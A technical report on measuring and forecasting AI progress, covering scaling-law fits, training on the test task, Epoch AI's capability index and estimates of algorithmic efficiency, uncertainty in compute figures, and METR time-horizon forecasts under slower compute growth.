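Choshen and colleagues consider an error of about 4% the best one can usually expect, since random restarts alone can change the loss by up to 3.5%. But small errors in loss correspond to large errors in compute. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss falls by 24% between a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens and one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6,500 times the compute. At that rate, a 4% error in loss corresponds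 to an almost fourfold difference in compute, and a 15% error to an almost 200-fold difference.

A developer can avoid borrowing a slope from other models by training the target model for a while. Choshen and colleagues found that about a third of a run is usually enough to estimate the final loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) applies the same idea to benchmark scores, using a neural network trained on the accuracy of public models at different points in their training. The network's average error was 1.99 points over 66 tasks, against 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked on families it had not seen. Neither method can make a prediction before the training run starts.

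### Design details instead of family labels

An intercept shows that one family is better than another but not why. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) replaced family labels with details of each model's architecture and training data, such as the share of computer code, for 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Many developers don't publish their data, so Liu and colleagues also had each model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt, then classified those texts as a rough guide to its training data.

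They predicted scores with decision trees, which split the models into groups by one feature at a time, and measured the average error on models left out of the fit.

| Benchmark | Log-linear fit, size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens | Trees, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
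| LAMBADA (predicting a word) | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

The extra features reduced the trees' error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. On MMLU and GSM8K, however, most of the improvement over the log-linear fit came from switching to trees with the same two inputs. Some of that improvement may be a hidden family effect. Models in a family often share a token count, so if a family has models in both the training and test sets, a tree can learn the family's typical performance from the count. Trees also can't extrapolate beyond the models in the data, and the dataset has few models above 50 billion parameters.

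Liu and colleagues also tested their pooled findings in controlled experiments, which few pooled studies do. Among the 92 models, those trained on a larger share of code tended to be better at programming and worse at ordinary language, with the best balance at 15–25% code. They trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures and found largely the same pattern. They also predicted that more web text makes models less truthful, and the experiments supported this for accuracy but not consistently for a loss-based version of the test. The experiments used 10 billion tokens per model, so they don't show whether the best mixture changes with scale.

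To check for publication selection, they regressed the apparent benefit of each architectural feature on its standard error, much as Egger's test does for clinical trials. The corrected benefits were small, such as 0.015 for a rotary encoding of word order and 0.023 for a newer type of normalisation. Each regression used only about six tasks, and no such test can account for designs that developers tried but never released.

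### The best models at each level of compute

Another way to pool different recipes is to fit the best results instead of the average. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered about 7,000 models released from 2022 to 2026, most of them adapted from a smaller number of base models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute stay below. The curve estimates what a good recipe can reach with that compute, so a weak family doesn't lower it.

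Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is looser than it sounds, because the share can't be more than 2 points too high, and at 96%, twice as many models as intended score above the curve. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

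The method failed on mathematics, where recipes improved too fast. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit on scores for a set of hard competition problems rose from 3% to 94% between the start and the end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A compute curve fitted to early mathematics scores would have predicted almost none of the later ones, even though the curve was an upper limit and not an average.

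### Tasks that do not follow the loss

The methods so far assume that scores improve smoothly with more compute. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested this with data from an earlier sweep by Gadre and others, who trained models of several sizes on several text collections and scored them on 46 tasks. They found a close linear relationship between the task score and a simple transformation of the pre-training loss in 18 of the 46 tasks (39%).

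On the other 28 tasks, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The models came from one research project and their compute was known, so differences between developers can't explain the irregularities.

The 39% can leave out tasks on which scaling works. Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but Ruan and colleagues' equation is S-shaped and would fit some of those tasks. Other tasks may show no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no apparent trend in a second sweep by Magnusson and others, whose models had similar losses, but improved clearly over the wider range in Gadre's sweep.

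Details of the test can matter as much as the models. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's sweep but improved smoothly in Magnusson's, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. The conclusions also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed better for a given loss than models trained on C4 when the loss was measured on C4 text, and worse when it was measured on computer code. If a pooled dataset mixes test versions and loss measurements, family intercepts therefore cannot remove all the resulting differences unless each family used the same test version and loss measurement throughout.

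### Families that have practised for the test

A family's intercept can also reflect how much its training resembled the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer may add question-and-answer text to the training data or choose the data mixture that scores best on well-known benchmarks. This isn't cheating, since the models need not have seen the test questions.

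They compared 56 base models and fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where r is the guessing rate, c is the compute at which scores start to rise and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. At equal compute, newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Then Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point.

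Fine-tuning also shrank the differences between families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was the best of three families on both tests, Llama 2 came next, and every Pythia model scored at the guessing rate. Afterwards, all three followed nearly the same line. Pythia had therefore been gaining from compute all along, but the gain did not show on the standard test. This casts doubt on Ruan and colleagues' family slopes (0.17 for Pythia and 0.52 for Llama 2). Part of that difference probably comes from familiarity with the test format rather than efficiency with compute.

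Two further experiments support this explanation. Older models that had practised on the task outscored unpractised ones by about as much as newer models did, 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the researchers scored MMLU by which answer a model assigned the highest probability, without listing the options, the newer models' advantage fell to less than 1 point. This suggests that much of the gain on MMLU came from skill at multiple-choice questions.

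The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as a test format, so it may have given older models an ability that newer ones already had. The original scores are better for judging how well a released model solves school problems, since the ability is real wherever it came from, but the adjusted scores are better for estimating how much pre-training compute contributes.

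Adjustment also makes the effect of compute easier to measure. Among the older models, a straight line against log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples. Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with pre-training, so an analyst could apply it to every model in a pooled dataset whose weights are available. The leading developers don't release the weights of their strongest models.

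## A capability index for frontier models with undisclosed training compute

For the strongest models, outsiders mostly have benchmark scores, without weights to fine-tune or a family of sizes to compare. Different models are also scored on different benchmarks. A 2023 model may have a score on MMLU and a 2025 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with no benchmark in common. Scores also reach a ceiling too quickly for any one benchmark to cover the whole period.

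*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and four co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models and tests on one scale, which Epoch AI updates as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team combined the scale with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. That figure depends on a slope estimated from 12 LLaMA models and on compute figures that many leading developers have never published.

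### Joining 38 benchmarks

The team gave each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. The equation

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

then predicts every score. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3. Examiners use nearly the same equation, under the name item response theory, to compare people who answered different questions.

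The data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. A model scored on benchmarks from two different periods links those benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has a score on the other's benchmark. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the easy benchmark and two units below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore four units harder, and the new model is four units more capable than the old one.

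An error in one model's score also affects comparisons between the models it links. If the third model's true level on the easy benchmark were 92% instead of 88%, the gap between the old and the new model would be 4.4 units. To get more links per model, the team dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Its main analysis also leaves out data from before 2023, when few models had scores on the same benchmarks.

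The scale has no natural zero or unit, because predictions stay the same when every capability and difficulty shifts by the same constant, or when they all double and the slopes halve. The team therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65, and the capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year. The public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, according to Epoch AI's notes on the method.

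The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate because every model scores near zero on it. A score of 5% is consistent with a slope of 1 and a difficulty 2.9 units above the model, or with a slope of 3 and a difficulty only 1 unit above it. A model one unit more capable would score 13% in the first case and 51% in the second. The team thinks its fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Later scores correct the estimate, but because the fit is joint, they also change the estimated capabilities of models with no new scores.

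### Differences that one number leaves out

A single capability predicts most scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors follow a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Models from two developers can therefore have the same index score but quite different strengths, and a highly specialised model can get a low score despite excelling at its speciality.

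*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. AI models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The split is not fully stable, because four of the statistical model's ten runs settled on a different solution, and this solution moves the dates when AI models match various groups of humans by months or years.

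The index also depends on which scores enter it. When a model had several results on the same benchmark, such as with and without worked examples in the prompt, the team kept the highest. Developers may report only flattering scores, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. To check whether developers had trained for well-known tests, the team estimated capabilities separately from 9 benchmarks on which large developers report results and 10 on which they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to between two and three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so the test neither establishes an effect nor rules out a moderate one.

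Pooling results from several developers can hide changes in each developer's trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's models had sped up at about that time while Anthropic's had not. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and then took the lead. Someone who looked only at the best score could conclude that the whole field had accelerated twice, when each company had accelerated once.

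It is also easy to detect a break in the trend where none exists. When the Rosetta Stone team simulated data with no acceleration, its method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez moved the public index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

### From capability to a yearly efficiency gain

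To estimate algorithmic progress, the team assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from scale, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. The logarithm is natural, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 2.3 × k units. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute.

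To keep the effect of better methods out of k, the team fitted a line within each of three four-model families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). The average slope was 0.168, or 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute. With this k, the team calculated b for every model that had a compute estimate and was not distilled from a larger model. Among those that set a new capability record, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, a year.

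| Family that supplies k | k | Gain per tenfold compute | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |

All three families come from one developer, and the frontier models are the same in every row, but the estimate goes from 4 to 20 because one slope is 0.12 instead of 0.20.

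Rewriting the formula shows why the estimate is so sensitive. Let s be the yearly rise in capability and g the yearly rise in ln F. Then Δb = s − k × g, and

yearly efficiency gain = exp(s/k) / exp(g)

The numerator is the growth in effective compute, the factor by which a developer with unchanged methods would have had to increase compute to keep up. The denominator is the growth in actual compute. With s = 0.55 and k = 0.168, effective compute grows 26-fold a year. The team's gain of 5.9 then implies that actual compute grew about 4.5-fold, which agrees with the four- to fivefold yearly growth in pre-training compute that Epoch AI reports elsewhere. Small changes in k greatly change the estimate of effective compute because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Effective compute grows 16-fold a year with the LLaMA 2 slope and 98-fold with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

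The published intervals leave out much of this uncertainty. The team calculated them from the scatter of b around its trend and treated each family's k as exact, although each k was estimated from four models. They were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope than of the other two but found no good reason to discard it. The comparison of LSTMs and Transformers suggested that better methods change k as well as b, but the team had too little data to check this.

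Other ways of choosing k give the same wide range. Fitting one line through all models with compute estimates, whatever their recipe, gives k = 0.22 and a gain of 2.7 times a year. Omitted-variable bias makes that slope too steep, so the gain comes out too low. Adding the release date to the regression gives a gain of 20 times a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Like Ho and colleagues' earlier fit, this regression can't easily separate date from compute, and noise in the compute figures lowers the estimate of k.

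The team also followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, and got a rate of 9 times a year. This group is less reliable than it sounds, because a model has a high b if it is capable for its recorded compute, and so models with underestimated compute are especially likely to be included.

### Direct comparisons between models

The fixed-threshold method does not require a slope. The Rosetta Stone paper applied it to ten capability bands, each 0.3 units wide, and measured how fast the minimum compute used in each band fell.

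The results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of 10. Bands that overlap by two thirds gave very different results. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300 times a year, and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10.

The width of the bands is one possible cause. At the average slope of 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about six times the compute. A weaker model can therefore use a sixth as much compute as a stronger one in the same band without any improvement in methods.

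Short gaps between releases make such differences look enormous. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. That rate is implausible because OpenAI and xAI had different methods at the same time, and the calculation treats that difference as progress over time.

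Aaron Scher directly compared models released between 2023 and 2025, measuring capability by an average of ten benchmarks from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Scher set thresholds five points apart and, for each one, fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, the weighted average was about 60-fold, and the estimate at the 45-point threshold was about 30,000-fold. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which critics considered wasteful, lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged.

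Scher's numbers measure how fast other developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, not how much further a frontier developer's next model will get with the same compute. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because the later developer knows the goal is achievable and can learn from the earlier model's output.

| Method | Yearly efficiency gain | Published range |
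|---|---|---|
| Slope from LLaMA families | 6 | 1–50 |
| One slope for all models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Regression with release date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Direct comparison in capability bands | 10 | 2–400 |
| Scher's thresholds | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted) | 2–30,000 |
| Scher's overall guess | 20 | 2–200 |
| Ho's overall guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges are not comparable because some are confidence intervals, some run from the lowest to the highest of several results, and the two overall guesses have 80% intervals based on judgment. Most of the methods also share the same compute estimates, so they are not seven independent measurements.

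In the newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Ho tests the guess that methods become 10 times as efficient each year by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. The guess implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient, which Ho finds hard to explain by changes in the algorithms alone. Ho thinks better data and improvements that grow with scale explain part of the difference, but isn't sure that these factors together account for a gain that large.

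### Models without published compute

Every estimate in the table needs a compute figure for each model. Epoch AI uses the developer's figure when there is one. Otherwise it estimates compute by counting operations or from the hardware used, as Thompson and colleagues did, but leading companies often publish too little for either method. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff acknowledge that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

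A closed model without a compute figure stays in the index but drops out of the efficiency estimate. Its absence can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a closed developer reaches some capability in January with 10^25 FLOP. An open developer matches it in June with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another open developer does so in December with 10^25. With all three models in the data, the compute needed does not fall during the year. Without the closed model, it seems to fall fivefold in six months, or 25-fold a year. If the missing model is instead a very efficient one from the end of the period, the estimate understates progress.

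The alternative is to guess, and many guesses start from a company's total supply of compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that the model took around 10^27 FLOP, which he inferred from Anthropic's overall supply. A company's supply limits the size of a training run but does not determine it, since the same chips also serve customers and run experiments.

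Anthropic has corrected such guesses before. Willison (2025) reproduced a note from a writer whose article had touched on the compute behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had told the writer that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

### Compute spent on other models and after pre-training

Even an exact figure for a model's own training run can leave out much of the compute behind it. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and used 3% of BERT's training compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 33 times if we count only the small model's run, but there is no gain if we count both runs, because they total 103% of the original compute.

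The right count depends on the question. A developer that already has the large model can produce the small one with 3% of the compute. But distillation could not have produced BERT's level of capability before someone had trained BERT, so the factor of 33 is a poor measure of how fast the frontier moves at a fixed compute budget. Training on text written by a stronger model causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

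The Rosetta Stone paper left distilled models out of its main estimate, but it could not do so reliably because companies seldom disclose how they made a model. According to the paper, for example, OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Putting the known distilled models back added a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, and gave a gain of about 5 times a year, so this choice mattered less than the choice of family. But this check can't correct for undisclosed distillation, which is present in both estimates.

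Compute figures also tend to leave out training done after pre-training. Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, in which they try many solutions to a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for o1-high, an early reasoning model, took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, so omitting it hardly matters. But compute for this stage was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and another tenfold increase would make it about equal to pre-training compute. A figure that counts only pre-training would then be about half the true total.

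Post-training can raise a model's index score even when pre-training loss barely changes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than o3 but a lower index score, 137 against 149.

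In the Rosetta Stone data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by 0.41 units, which at the average slope is equivalent to about 11 times the compute. An analyst who recorded only pre-training compute would attribute the whole difference to better methods. But some of it came from extra training compute, and some from compute at the time of use, since the version of 3.7 Sonnet in the data could reason at length before it answered.

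Ho's essay lists estimates that early reasoning training improved some benchmark results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute, and that individual techniques applied after pre-training usually matched a 5- to 30-fold increase. There is too little public data on the compute involved to estimate a yearly rate.

### Overstated compute and understated progress

Like McCandlish, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that McCandlish also credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms.

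Anthropic gave only the limit of 10^26 FLOP and no figures for individual models. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit includes reinforcement learning, which makes it more informative than a figure for pre-training alone. But it covers only most of the 2026 models, and a reply on the same page points out that Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5, Anthropic's largest recent models, could have used more. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos may therefore be right even if most public estimates were too high.

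The effect on a single comparison is simple. Suppose a model from 2024 used 10^25 FLOP and a new model matches it a year later with 10^24. The true efficiency gain is 10. If outsiders believe that the new model used 3 × 10^24, they calculate a gain of 3.3. Overstating the newer model's compute by a factor of 3 understates the gain by the same factor of 3. In general,

measured gain = old compute / (overstatement × new compute) = true gain / overstatement

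The index gives the same result. Overstating compute by a factor of m lowers the calculated b by k × ln m. After dividing by k and taking the exponential, the calculated gain is too small by a factor of m, whatever the value of k.

The error in a yearly rate depends on how the error in the compute estimates changes over time. If outsiders overstate every model's compute by the same factor, the rate stays correct, as does the slope of a scaling curve. Overstating compute only for newer models makes the rate too low, while overstating it only for older models makes the rate too high. The table is based on the index's estimate of 5.9 times a year, with the assumption that the compute figures were accurate at the start of a two-year period and that the overstatement then grew steadily.

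| Overstatement after two years | True yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| none | 5.9 |
| 2 times | 8.3 |
| 5 times | 13 |
| 10 times | 19 |

These corrections assume that k comes from the LLaMA families, whose compute is fairly easy to estimate from Meta's disclosures. In a pooled fit, the same errors would also make the slope on compute too flat, which would raise the estimated gain and partly cancel the correction.

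It is unclear how much of this applies to the published sixfold estimate. Its data end in November 2025, according to the summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* on Epoch AI's website, so they include none of the 2026 models to which the 10^26 limit applies. Anthropic's remark about public estimates also concerns only its own models, and neither OpenAI nor Google has reported similar errors in outsiders' estimates of theirs.

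Splitting the growth of effective compute allows a comparison between the index and Kaplan's claim that better methods have dominated. With the average slope, better methods account for 54% of the logarithmic growth and more compute for 46%. The methods share is 45% with the LLaMA 2 slope and 67% with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. If frontier compute had in fact doubled each year instead of growing 4.5-fold, the average slope would imply a methods share of 79% and an efficiency gain of 13 times a year.

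The index is therefore consistent with Kaplan's claim, but confirming it would require better compute figures. Mertens and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that compute explains most progress at the frontier, from a dataset that used outside estimates of the largest models' compute. If those estimates are too high for the newest models, the analysis attributes some progress to compute growth that did not happen. Anthropic knows its own compute and can calculate how much of its models' progress came from it, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation because Anthropic has published loss and capability scores without the compute for each model.

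## Forecasting AI time horizons if compute growth slows

Efficiency estimates like those from the capability index describe a period in which compute and methods advanced together. Forecasters also want to know what would happen if compute growth slowed, for instance because data centres take longer to build or governments limit large training runs. Whitfill and colleagues gave one of the few quantitative answers in November 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

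### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and uses their typical completion time as the measure of a task's difficulty. An AI agent, which is a model that can use tools and work through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5 it is about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

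The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the task, such as freelancers, so someone who already knew the project might do a two-hour task in much less time. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

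The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. METR noted in its original paper that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024, which would be eightfold growth a year.

Time horizons have no maximum, but the tasks used to measure them can saturate, and by early 2026 they were nearly too easy for the best models. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that interval covers more than two years of progress. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had only guesses of how long some of them take humans. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

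METR updated its time horizon measurement in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The trend in time horizons and forecasts based on it therefore mostly describe work that a program can check.

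### Why horizon growth might follow compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues start with two assumptions. The first equation makes the horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A:

Y = F(A × C)

The other equation describes how methods improve. The only input is E, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

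Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, that ratio settles down only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives

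growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, the two results combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

When γ is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. If γ had been falling, the same growth in compute would have lengthened the horizon more and more slowly.

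They also checked γ on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share a recipe. Log horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute, with similar slopes in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models whose balance of parameters and training data was far from optimal. The estimated slope, γ, is about 0.454, so doubling training compute with fixed methods lengthens the horizon by 37%.

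This evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally does. The points also level off at the top, which could mean that γ falls as compute grows.

### The projected delays

For the forecast, the team compiled OpenAI's compute spending since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. For spending up to 2030, it used the company's own projections, as reported in the press, and it assumed that growth stays at the 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows.

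A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if horizons double every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that, a milestone five doublings away arrives on time, one eight doublings away arrives 20 months late, and one ten doublings away arrives 34 months late.

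If γ falls with scale, the delays grow. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a version with diminishing returns, in which a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The main forecast is therefore a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if they increase.

The dates now look too late, since horizons have lengthened faster than one doubling every seven months. The size of the delay is more interesting because it depends on how horizons respond to compute. The team describes the OpenAI scenario as mainly illustrative and offers a web tool where users can enter other compute paths.

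### What steady growth cannot test

The forecast assumes that methods improve only as fast as experiment compute allows. Data from 2019 to 2025 cannot test this assumption, because compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates. Compute and the date therefore rose together, and a regression of the horizon on both fits equally well whether the growth is attributed to compute, to the date, or to any mix of the two. The pooled language-model fits had a milder form of this problem.

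The check on Llama and Qwen measures how the time horizon changes with compute when methods are fixed, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how compute affects methods.

The alternative assumption is that methods improve independently of compute. The published estimates imply that training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year and contributed 52% of horizon growth, while better methods contributed the other 48%. The table compares the two assumptions.

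| Growth of compute | Doubling time if methods depend on compute | Doubling time if methods improve regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9-fold a year, as before | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half that rate, about 2-fold a year | 14 months | 9.4 months |
| None | no further growth | 14.5 months |

Both columns fit the past equally well. They diverge only when compute growth changes, which is the situation the forecast is about.

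The truth probably lies between them, since people also contribute to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the equation for methods, using an earlier estimate that labour makes up about two thirds of the research input at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45%, almost as much as before, because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year and so contributed little to the growth. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, effective labour can grow far faster than that. The main model assumes that this doesn't happen, and the team says that its forecast holds only until it does.

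The model also assumes that training and experiments grow together, but a policy might restrict only one. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would leave developers free to spend more on experiments. With the appendix's value of 0.95 for λ/β, horizons would then keep growing at about half their old rate. Even that estimate assumes that better methods help as much at a fixed scale as at a growing one, and the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that some of the methods with the largest gains help less at a fixed scale.

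### A fourth generation of models

The three invented generations from the start of the report illustrate the difference. With rising budgets, their average scores were 22, 32 and 42, at average compute of 10^21, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Each new generation gained 4 points from a hundredfold increase in compute and 6 points from a better recipe. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the average score of a fourth generation.

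Extending a line through the generation averages against time gives 52 for the next generation. The pooled line has a slope of 4.4 points per tenfold increase in compute and passes through 32 at 10^23 FLOP, so it gives 32 + 4 × 4.4 = 49.6 if the fourth generation averages 10^27 FLOP.

| Fourth generation | True average | Line against time | Pooled compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and methods advance as before | 52 | 52 | 49.6 |
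| Compute advances, methods stall | 46 | 52 | 49.6 |
| Methods advance, compute stays flat | 48 | 52 | 40.8 |

Both forecasts are good when compute and methods keep advancing together. The line against time is exactly right in that case, even though it contains no information about compute, because it extrapolates the trend. The other rows require forecasting the effect of an intervention. The line against time misses by 6 points when methods stall and by 4 when compute stays flat. The pooled line is no better. With flat compute, it predicts 40.8, which is below the 42 that generation C already averages, because it cannot represent a better recipe at the same compute.

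A compute cap is an intervention of this kind, and its effect depends on how recipes respond. If recipes keep improving at their old pace, keeping the fourth generation at 10^25 FLOP lowers its average by 4 points, from 52 to 48. If recipes improve only when compute grows, as in the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, the average eventually stays at 42, a loss of 10 points. The pooled line predicts a loss of 8.8 points. This is close to 10 because, if compute also drives recipe improvements, its real effect is the slope across generations, 5 points per tenfold increase. If recipes improve independently, the real effect is only 2 points per tenfold increase.

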